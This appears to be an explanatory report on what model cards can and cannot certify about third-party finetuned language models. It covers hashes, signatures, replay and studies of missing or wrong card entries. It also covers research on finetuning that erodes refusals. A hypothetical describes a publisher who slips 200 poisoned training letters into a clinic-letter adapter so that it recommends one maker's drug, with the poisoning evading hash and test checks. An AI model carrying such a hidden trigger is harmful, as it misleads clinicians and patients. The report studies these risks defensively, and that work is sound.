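# What a model card can and cannot certify about a third-party finetuned model

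## Finetuned models, model cards and three kinds of claim

A finetuned language model is a published model that someone has trained further, usually on much less text and for a narrower job. Many organisations download finetuned models from publishers they may know only by an account name. Most of what they learn about a model's history comes from its model card, a document that the publisher writes and attaches to the files. A recipient can check some statements on the card in minutes. Checking others requires the publisher's help or a lot of computing, and a few cannot be checked by any method available today.

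### Weights, base models and finetunes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The program turns text into numbers, passes these through many layers of multiplications by the weights, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Training sets the weights by running text through the model, measuring how far its predictions were from the word that actually followed, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody can tell what a model will do by inspecting its weights, and this causes most of the trouble with model cards.

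A finetune starts from a published model, called its base model. In supervised finetuning, the publisher continues training on pairs of a prompt and the answer the model should give. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Either method can change all the weights, or it can leave them fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging, without any training. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, but makes it somewhat less accurate.

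Merging and quantization are not strictly finetuning, but they also produce new models from existing weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counts a model as derived if its maker trained, quantized or merged another model's weights, but not if its maker reused only the architecture or code.

### Who publishes them, and what the recipient gets

Most finetunes reach their users through a hub, a website where anyone with an account can upload a model. The largest is Hugging Face, which the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy in September 2026. Huang (2026) reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users. Both companies and a great many individuals publish finetunes. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring survey of the platform that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads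 in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and that individuals and small collectives now do much of the quantizing, adapting and redistributing.

They build on a few popular families. Qwen, a series of open models from Alibaba, had more than 170,000 derivatives by the end of November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). A finetune is often several steps removed from its base. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the declared parentage of 1.86 million models, including an IBM language model with 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen descended directly from IBM's model, five of them finetunes and the rest quantizations, and every later generation came through two of those finetunes. A recipient of a model from the last generation depends on what several publishers did in turn. Even the declared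 base may be a repackaged model. Unsloth, a community account that publishes other developers' models in quantized and ready-to-finetune builds, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, according to Constellation Research, citing the platform's summer report.

The recipient also cannot count on earlier users to have found the faults. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that 85.6% of the 2.96 million public models on the hub at the end of July 2026 had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

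The download contains the weights, some configuration files and, usually, a card. Most open models are "open-weight", which Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, define as a release of the weights without the training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the formal definition of open source. Small publishers may withhold data because it is confidential, belongs to someone else, or is their only advantage over competitors. Hugging Face tells new publishers in its course, *Building a model card*, that cards "are not a requirement", and Laufer and colleagues found one on about two thirds of models.

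### Where the model card came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format to address a different problem. Commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on some groups of people than on others, and people discovered this only after the systems were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her own face. The paper suggested that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, similar to the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply. The record had nine sections, from basic details and intended use to training data and caveats. Its main part was a table of test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age with gender, so that a buyer could see for whom the model worked badly.

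This was a form for developers describing their own model, and it had no entry for a parent model. One of the paper's two sample cards describes a smile detector that its developers had pretrained for face recognition and then finetuned, but the card does not identify the pretrained model. Mitchell and colleagues also did not insist on training data, which "may not be possible to provide in practice", and the second sample card, for a classifier of toxic comments, lists its data as proprietary. They acknowledged the larger limit that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and recommended outside audits alongside the card.

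Chae and colleagues recount that after Mitchell moved to Hugging Face, the company built the idea into its hub. A card there is a text file named README.md, with a header of named fields above a body of free prose. The header is written in YAML, a simple notation for settings. Hugging Face's documentation page, *Model Cards*, lists fields for the licence, datasets, base model and evaluation results, among others. A publisher can fill them in through a web form or by editing the file, and many training libraries write some of them automatically at upload. The hub uses the header to build the model's page. It uses the `base_model` field to display the parent model and, unless the publisher sets the relation by hand, to infer whether the new model is a finetune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. OpenCSG's *Model Cards* describes the same arrangement on another hub.

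The header gave the card the field for ancestry that the original form lacked, but it did not add proof that the entry is true. A mistyped or invented base model looks the same on the page as a correct one, so the family trees of Laufer and colleagues, which rely on these fields, show only declared descent. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) write in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that the information "must be taken at face value" by the recipient, since nothing prevents the publisher from lying.

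### An invented finetune

In a hypothetical case, a small company wants a model that drafts letters from a clinic to a patient's family doctor. It trains a LoRA adapter for an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, using 20,000 examples, each pairing consultation notes with a finished letter. It uploads the adapter with a model card, and a hospital group considers using it.

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, the adapter supplies two thin matrices, *B* with *m* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *n* columns, where *r* is the rank, here 16. The model uses *W* + *sBA* in place of *W*, where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which add *r*(*m* + *n*) parameters for each adapted matrix.

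Suppose the base model has 32 layers with seven matrices each: two of 4,096 by 4,096, two of 4,096 by 1,024, and three of 4,096 by 14,336. A rank-16 adapter adds 1,310,720 trainable parameters per layer, or 41,943,040 in all, which is about half a percent of the base model's parameter count. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter file is about 84 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base weights.

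The company trains for 3 epochs, or passes through all 20,000 examples, in batches of 32. The software adjusts the adapter once per batch, so one epoch takes 20,000 ÷ 32 = 625 steps and the whole run takes 1,875.

An adapter does nothing without its base, so the hospital group has to obtain both, and the base has to be the one the adapter was trained on. The adapter will load onto any model whose matrices have the same shapes, including a related model with different weights, and the software may not warn the user.

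### Identity, process and behaviour

Almost everything on a model card is a claim about identity, process or behaviour. Identity claims identify the files the card describes. Process claims cover the base model, data and training steps used to produce those files. Behaviour claims describe what the model does when someone runs it.

| Kind of claim | Typical lines on the clinic-letter card |
|---|---|
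| Identity | This card describes version 1.0 of the adapter, for use with this exact release of the base |
| Process | Rank-16 adapter on the named 8-billion-parameter base; 20,000 examples; 3 epochs; batches of 32 |
| Behaviour | Drafts letters from consultation notes; does not invent medicines; scores on a set of test letters |

In practice, these kinds of claim are often mixed together. In late October 2026, the front page of Hugging Face's model list, *Models*, included an upload whose long name began with "Qwen3.8-27B", included "Uncensored" and ended in "GGUF", the file format. The name alone contains a process claim (the base is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen) and a behaviour claim (the model refuses less than its parent), and a recipient sees both before opening the card.

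Two common entries, the licence and "intended use", fit these kinds of claim only indirectly. A licence is a permission, but the publisher's right to grant it depends on the base model's terms, and therefore on a process claim. This matters in practice because Laufer and colleagues found that licences drifted from restrictive to permissive down the family trees, sometimes contrary to the parent model's terms. "Intended use" records a purpose, but if it is read as an assurance that the model is fit for that purpose, it becomes a behaviour claim, often an untested one.

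### Hash, signature, attestation, replay

Four terms describe the evidence that can support a claim. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for any file, from a single letter to a whole model, and changing one bit of the file produces an entirely different hash. Nobody has published a feasible way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

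The publisher signs a file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever controls the private key vouched for exactly this file. It does not show whether the description of the file is true.

An attestation is a signed statement about a specific file, tied to evidence that someone other than the signer can check. To make the card's line "we trained for 1,875 steps" an attestation, the clinic-letter company must not only sign it but also tie it to the hash of the finished adapter and to records of the run that an outsider can examine.

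One way to examine them is replay, which means repeating a recorded step and comparing the outcome with the recorded one. For example, a verifier could load the saved state of the run after step 1,000, feed in the 32 examples recorded for step 1,001, and check whether the resulting adapter matches the one the company saved next. Behavioural tests can be replayed in the same way, using the recorded prompts and answers instead of training steps.

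### Why evidence for one claim does not settle another

If the hash of the download matches the hash on the card, the hospital group has the file the card's author meant, but the match doesn't show which base model or data produced it. The company may also have documented its training run faithfully and then uploaded the adapter from an earlier attempt. Only comparing the download with the documented run's final output would reveal this. Even a complete, true account of all 1,875 steps doesn't show how the model will handle a consultation unlike any of the 20,000 in the training set, and somebody has to run the model to find out.

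However, running the model does not reveal how it was trained. Many different training runs produce models with the same test score, so a model that scores well on clinic letters may still have an undeclared base or have been trained on the test letters. A score also applies only to the file that the tester ran. Mitchell and colleagues printed results for two versions of their toxicity classifier side by side, because the first had performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and the later one treated such terms more evenly. Anyone who attached the later version's accurate scores to the earlier file would have greatly overestimated how evenly it treated those terms.

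Of the three kinds of claim, identity tells a recipient the least on its own, because it establishes only which file they have. But a training record or test result that nobody has tied to that file may be evidence about a different model.

### Honest and dishonest publishers

Mitchell and colleagues worried about misleading cards "whether intended or unintended", and the value of a check depends heavily on which kind the recipient has. An honest company might name the chat version of the base model when it trained on the plain one, or copy last month's card and forget to change the number of epochs. It may also leave things out for good reasons, as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out; patients' letters, for example, do not belong on a public website. Simple consistency checks are good at catching mistakes, because nobody has designed the mistakes to pass them.

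A publisher who wants to deceive can read about the same checks and work around them. Suppose the company swaps 200 of its 20,000 examples for letters that recommend one manufacturer's drug whenever a certain diagnosis comes up. The base, the rank, the number of examples and the 1,875 steps on the card remain correct. The adapter still matches its hash, and the signature is valid. Tests on ordinary letters may well show no problem if that diagnosis is rare. To find the swap, a verifier would need to inspect the training letters, which the company has a legitimate reason to withhold, or search the model for a behaviour that nobody has described.

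## Reading a model card: what is missing and what is wrong

A model card can omit information or contain false information. If an entry is missing, the hospital group can ask the clinic-letter company about it, but a false entry gives the group no reason to ask. Researchers have counted omissions many times but have measured false entries much less, because they can count omissions from the card alone but need outside evidence to detect a false entry.

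### Who could know each entry to be true

Eight entries on the clinic-letter card matter to the hospital group's decision. One covers hyperparameters, the settings of the training run, such as the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

| Entry | Who could know it to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The publisher; sometimes anyone who can compare the two models | Hashes of the base files that the run loaded; a comparison of weights |
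| Training data | The publisher, and only in part if the data came from elsewhere | The data, or a hash of it from before the run, with records that tie it to the training steps |
| Method | The publisher; anyone can see from the files whether the release is an adapter | Training code and the log of the run |
| Hyperparameters | The publisher; anyone can read an adapter's rank from its files | The settings file and log, with saved states that a verifier can replay |
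| Scores | Anyone with the weights, the test questions and the exact settings | Questions, answers, scoring code and the hash of the tested file |
| Safety tests | Anyone with the same materials, but only for the tests on the list | The prompts and attacks tried, the answers and the failures |
| Limits | Nobody in full; the publisher knows the failures it has seen | Inputs that reproduce each known failure |
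| Licence | The owners of the base, the data and the finetune; in a dispute, a court | The licence text, copyright notices, and the terms of the base and data |

An adapter reveals more about its training than most finetunes do. Its configuration file normally lists its rank and the matrices it changes, and the shapes of the adapter's own thin matrices confirm the rank. If the card gives rank 16 for a rank-8 adapter, the hospital group can catch the mistake in a minute. But the finished weights don't record the 3 epochs or the 20,000 examples.

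The data entry is the hardest to support, and sometimes even the publisher cannot vouch for it. If the company had another language model write half of its practice letters, the finetune may have picked up that model's behavior, including its refusals. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage" problem and report that publishers rarely disclose such influences in any standard way. A card that lists "20,000 letters" would be accurate but would omit that another model wrote 10,000 of them.

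### How much is missing

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They found a card for 498, an explicit licence for 425 and safety-specific fields for 376. They searched for safety content by keyword, using a list of risks from the US standards agency NIST, so the search could match a disclaimer as easily as a test report. Many safety sections gave only warnings such as "may generate harmful content" and reported no test protocol or observed failures, but Chae and colleagues did not count how many.

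Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reached a similar judgement in *AI Transparency Atlas* from a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards also used 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information alone, so a recipient comparing two cards must first work out which sections correspond.

Documentation is much thinner below the top 500. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used an open-source generator from the security organisation OWASP to turn each model's public information into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of details such as datasets, licence, settings and known risks. The generator scored each inventory out of 100.

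The mean score of 54.31, about half the available marks, overstates how complete the documentation is. A fifth of the marks go to formal fields, such as a serial number, that every inventory contained, and no model scored below 46.60. The average on the part of the score that covers model-card content was 19.51%. Only 16.74% of the inventories listed technical limitations, and 25.40% listed hyperparameters. Nearly all had a description, but just 211 of the 97,940 descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

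Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. It found no evaluation metric or statement of intended use for any model, whereas Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics on more than 90% of the cards they examined. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear, so their other percentages may also be too low.

The hospital group is considering a finetune, but neither of these large counts separates finetunes from other models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) is mainly about repairing the safety of finetuned models, but it also reports what their cards document. To choose models for testing, Han and Takahashi collected 3,353 finetunes and adapters of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the clinic-letter company's base model. They kept the 2,322 whose cards contained words about finetuning or safety,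 and used a language model to classify what each card documented. By the model's judgment, 2,085 cards documented the method, 1,878 the task, 815 the training data and 324 safety. Only 213 cards, about 6% of the original collection, documented all four.

Even 324 is a generous count, because the question about safety covered any safety-related intent. Han and Takahashi's shortlist includes an "uncensored" adapter that got a "yes" for its safety note because it removes the base model's default refusals. The judge model was also small (8 billion parameters) and may have misread some cards.

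Two further studies looked at fewer models in more detail. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 popular sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked 39 elements on each model's card. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 378 models sampled from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models. The table compares the share of models for which each study found an entry. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

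| Study | Models | Training data | Licence | Scores | Safety or risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | – | 85% | – | 75% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | 39% | 73% | 0% (probably the generator) | 10% |
| Han and Takahashi | 3,353 finetunes and adapters of one base | 24% | – | – | 10% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment classifiers | 32% | – | 40% | 4% |
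| Chen and colleagues | 378 popular text-generation models | 23% | 72% | 17% | – |

The figures in the safety column range from 4% to 75%, probably mostly because the studies covered different kinds of publishers and counted different things as an entry. Chae and colleagues looked largely at models from big developers and counted a keyword as an entry, while Kadasi and colleagues looked at small classifiers and required information under the heading of bias, risks and limitations. The figures for training data agree better, and in every study that measured this, most publishers did not say what they had trained on.

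A model's download count is an unreliable guide to how complete its card is. Across the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance information the cards contained, and who had developed the model mattered far more. Kadasi and colleagues found that popular classifiers had fuller cards, but their sample included models that hardly anyone downloads.

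### How much is wrong

Some published figures count missing and incorrect fields together. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues as having covered 1.82 million models and found that 96% had at least one missing or incorrect critical field. Chen and colleagues collected metadata for 1,817,398 models but assessed its quality only on their sample of 378, so the 96% cannot describe the whole hub.

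It also reveals little about errors. In the sample, 83% of models had no performance figures, and 77% of those that should have cited a training dataset did not. If these two omissions were independent and the second rate held for every model, only about 4% of models (0.17 × 0.23) would have both entries. Omissions alone could produce the 96%, even if every statement on every card were true.

Chen and colleagues measured errors separately from omissions for one field, the base model. When publishers named a base model, they were right 97% of the time, but they declared only 69% of the relationships that existed. Omission was therefore a much bigger problem than error for this field, at least among popular models. These figures can't show whether an omission was deliberate, because a publisher who conceals a base model leaves the same blank field as one who forgot to fill it in.

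A model card can also name a licence sincerely when the model lacks the documents the licence needs to take effect. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,077 models that their publishers had labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These permissive licences let anyone reuse the work on condition that copies carry the licence text and the copyright notices. Of the models audited, 95.8% lacked the full text and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Someone who passes on a model without the required text and notices may unknowingly breach its licence.

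Adapters often have no licence label. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports that 56.67% of models declared as adapters of another model omit the licence, and that the licence "drifts" in 8.05% of the links between a finetune and its parent. The hospital group should therefore read the base model's terms as well as the label on the adapter.

Scores should be the easiest entries to test, because anyone with the model can rerun the evaluation. Kadasi and colleagues tried this with the 500 sentiment classifiers, about 60% of which had no reported score. When they ran the rest on public collections of tweets, product reviews and financial news, about 88% did worse than their cards claimed. The researchers conclude that 88% of the models' authors overstate performance.

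The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Almost none of the cards gave details of the test data, so Kadasi and colleagues substituted other data from a similar field. This could have lowered the models' scores, because a classifier usually does worse on text unlike what it has seen. The new tests could also have raised some scores, because they included the training portions of the public datasets, on which some of the models had been trained.

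A further test used 1,000 Reddit comments. The mean F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.41, compared with 0.74 reported on the model cards. But the people who labelled the comments agreed only moderately, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so even an excellent classifier would have been marked wrong on some comments.

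The study gives good reason to doubt that a card's score will carry over to other text. But to show that a publisher misreported a score, someone would have to repeat the original test with the same questions, settings and model file, and few cards give enough detail for that. Liu and colleagues sampled 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face. Few were about benchmarks, but those included reports that users could not reproduce published scores.

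The best-known dispute over a finetune's scores concerned Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, released it in September 2024 as a finetune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. Within days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it scored lower than Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, but new uploads did not resolve the dispute.

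The following month Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a new evaluation. He traced part of the discrepancy to a bug in the scoring code. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored about 70% instead of the announced 79%. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a wrong file, a scoring bug or fabrication explained the discrepancy.

### What EU law requires of a finetuner

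The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them, to have a copyright policy, and to publish a summary of the training content. Most finetuners don't count as providers. According to the European Commission's FAQ, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, they have to document only the changes they made and the new training data.

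The clinic-letter company is far below the threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words and word fragments) processed. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and each pair of notes and letter contains 1,000 tokens. The company's run then processes 20,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 60 million tokens, while the threshold, one third of the original training, is 5 trillion. The company would have to train on about 83,000 times as many tokens to reach it.

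According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the one-third threshold is only an indicator of what matters, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines also do not specify whether a series of small modifications is counted together.

According to Orrick, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update the documentation for finetunes below the threshold. This implies that the job stays with the original provider, although that provider may not know about the finetune and the Act does not require the finetuner to tell it anything. Orrick sees a possible exception for someone who puts the modified model on the market under their own name or trademark. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts, but this is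 awkward for open models because a provider that restricts use or modification can lose the Act's open-source exemptions.

Those exemptions create another gap for recipients. A provider that releases a model free of charge under a genuinely free licence may not have to write the documentation for authorities or downstream companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

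Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the providers' duties with fines. This did not by itself make small finetuners responsible for the same documents. The one-third criterion still comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the maker of an older base model may not yet have produced the documents a finetuner would want to pass on.

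The clinic-letter company's most immediate duties may come from the base model's licence and from whatever laws other than the AI Act apply to software that drafts clinical letters.

### Why cards are still worth having

A sceptic could conclude from these problems that model cards are not worth reading, since publishers write them about their own products and have every reason to be selective. Chae and colleagues concede this point and also discuss "safetywashing", in which an organisation discloses enough to look safe without becoming safer. Legal scholars have similarly criticised nutrition labels and privacy notices for being expensive to produce and often failing to inform the people they are for.

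Chae and colleagues reply that a model card has more capable readers than a privacy notice does. The hospital group's engineers know how to use the name of a base model or a licence. The company already knows which base it used and how long it trained, so writing this down takes little time and saves every recipient from working it out. Chen and colleagues found that declared base models were 97% accurate, which suggests that such entries are usually reliable when nobody has a motive to lie. Finding the gaps is also cheap. Mamirov and colleagues automatically scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total.

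A card also puts the publisher on record. If the company writes "We tested version 1.0 on 500 letters and found an invented medicine in three" and this turns out to be false, the hospital group has something definite to complain about. "May make mistakes" gives the group no such grounds, because it can hardly turn out to be false. Reflection 70B came under scrutiny so quickly because its publisher had announced particular scores on public benchmarks, which others could run for themselves.

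This works only if there is someone to hold to account. An anonymous publisher can abandon one account and open another, whereas a company with customers and a signed contract has more to lose. A long card also doesn't show that the model is good. Kadasi and colleagues found only weak correlations, at most 0.23, between how fully publishers documented their classifiers and how well those classifiers performed. The hospital group would do better to ask for a few entries specific enough to be proved wrong, and to have the company repeat them in the contract.

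## Why an accurate card still does not predict behaviour

Even if the clinic-letter card is accurate and complete, the hospital group can't tell from it whether the model will explain how to forge a prescription if asked. The developer may have published tests showing that the base model reliably refused such requests. But training on letters also changes how the model responds to requests that have nothing to do with letters, in ways that can't be predicted from the card.

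### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers normally give chat models safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for help with things like malware or illegal drugs. Finetuning can change this behaviour even if the finetuner doesn't intend it to, and researchers call this change safety drift.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that finetuning on ordinary data can make a model's answers to harmful instructions more harmful. They finetuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave each finetuned model 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Finetuning on ten deliberately chosen examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction. Harmfulness scores also rose, though by less, after finetuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections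 of everyday instructions and answers.

More recent measurements cover more models and subjects. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four chat models on harmless data, for one epoch each. They averaged the refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table shows this average before finetuning and the change afterwards in percentage points. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

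| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions (Dolly) | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 finetunes refused less often than the models they started from. The subject of the training data is a poor guide to the size of the drop, since training on code lowered one model's refusal rate by 64.5 points and another's by 0.3. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between figures mean little. Refusal rates can also vary widely between the test sets that make up an average. After training on medical data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one public test set, HarmBench,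 and 22.1% of those in another, AdvBench.

Seth and colleagues also built a clinical assistant by finetuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Anyone who tested only its medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

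General safety tests can be just as uninformative about a specialised model. In another case study, Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. But on prompts designed to elicit unlawful lending decisions, 96% of its answers cited characteristics such as sex or religion, up from 67% before finetuning. The base model already did this often, and a general refusal rate would not have revealed it.

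*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* might interest the hospital group more because it used real correspondence. Training on 5,000 pairs of messages from a booking service's customer support cut the average rate of strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits across several open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal data. Clinic letters contain a lot of personal data unless somebody removes it, so the hospital group should ask whether the company removed it before training.

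A finetuned model's behaviour also depends on language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that harmful compliance rose fourfold for some combinations of training and test languages, and much less for others.

### Many finetunes change little

These results come mostly from finetunes that researchers made for their experiments. Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had published, and found smaller changes. Eight relatives of Meta's chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower than it on safety. One of the eight was the pretrained model that the chat model was itself finetuned from, and without it the average drop is about 3.1 points. One finetune scored 6 points higher than the chat model, and the finetunes of a small Qwen model showed no average drop in safety. But a version whose publisher had removed its refusals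 lost only 1.9 points, so the tests may not have been very sensitive.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that many experiments choose their training settings arbitrarily. They looked for settings that made a model good at its new task, as a real finetuner would. After five epochs of training on tasks such as school maths and science questions, both of their 8-billion-parameter models gave about as many harmful answers as before. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became safer, and only a 1-billion-parameter Llama model became more harmful on average.

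Training time may explain part of the disagreement with Seth and colleagues. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and less common later, while Seth and colleagues stopped after one. But Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also trained for up to five epochs in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, and their models' harmfulness stayed high or kept rising. The "3 epochs" on the clinic-letter card therefore fits either outcome. Changing the test or the automated judge that scores the answers can also reverse a conclusion.

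*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, the largest survey, covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal finetunes. It reports that models often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. A recipient therefore can't assume that a finetune is as safe as its base, or that it is less safe.

### Why training on letters affects refusals at all

One explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of what the weights encode, and that training on another task accidentally overwrites it. A model's weights can be written as one long list of numbers, which makes the model a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Finetuning moves that point. A direction in this space is a particular pattern of changes to the weights. The hypothesis is that safety behaviour depends on only a few directions.

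Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed this movement during training. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights, which gave them a "danger direction" *V*. They obtained a "safety direction" in the same way from a copy trained to prefer safe answers. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θₜ for the weights after *t* steps of ordinary finetuning, the distance moved along *V* is

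*p*(*t*) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, *V*⟩ / ‖*V*‖,

where the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, and ‖*V*‖ is the length of *V*.

Finetuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples moved it steadily along the danger direction. Over the first 6 units of distance, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed, but the score dropped below 1. If other finetunes behave like this, two runs of slightly different length could differ greatly in safety. The model barely moved along the safety direction. This fits less well with the idea that task training simply overwrites safety training, because one would then expect the model to move backwards along that direction.

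*Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports a finetune that raised the rate of harmful answers in Korean by 14.1 points. Two random changes to the weights, each as large as the finetune's in every part of the model, had no detectable effect, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. The finetune also made the model worse at the task it was finetuned for, so general damage could explain the rise. But another finetune, which improved the model's news summaries, also raised the rate of harmful answers, by 4.5 points.

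The claim that safety depends on a few directions of its own is more doubtful. Seth and colleagues call it contested, citing 2025 work by Ponkshe and colleagues that found that the weight changes behind safety and those behind useful skills are not linearly separable. If so, nobody can protect safety without also restricting useful skills.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* that a layer's output can shift even if its own weights barely change, because its input can change. A layer multiplies its weights *W* by its input activations *h*, the numbers that arrive from the layer before. Small changes in both alter the product by approximately *W*Δ*h* + Δ*Wh*, so the first term remains even when Δ*W* is close to zero. For a fixed prompt, the input can change only if earlier weights have changed. The argument therefore applies to methods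 that protect some layers or directions and leave the rest free to change, but not to a method that freezes everything.

Fraser and colleagues found that the content of the training data affects safety more than the process of finetuning does. They had a model answer the training questions, then finetuned it on its own answers. Its safety declined far less than when it was finetuned on harmless answers written by people. So the decline seems to depend on how the new data differs from what the model would have written anyway. A card could list the number of letters, their subject and their language without showing that difference.

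### The same recipe can produce different models

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which the software derives from a number called a seed. Fraser and colleagues repeated each finetuning run with five seeds, changing nothing else, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model finetuned on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests between two models that would have had the same card.

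Even one finished model can score differently when the same test is repeated. Chat software usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the test on the same model at a temperature of 0.7, the results varied, generally more for finetunes than for base models. A higher temperature made the Llama finetunes more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

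Two models with the same average failure rate may still fail on different prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) studied this with jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past a model's refusals. The study covered 25 recipes for the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. For each recipe, it took three models pretrained with different seeds and gave two copies of each the same safety training, again with different seeds. This produced 150 models, each with 1 billion parameters. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

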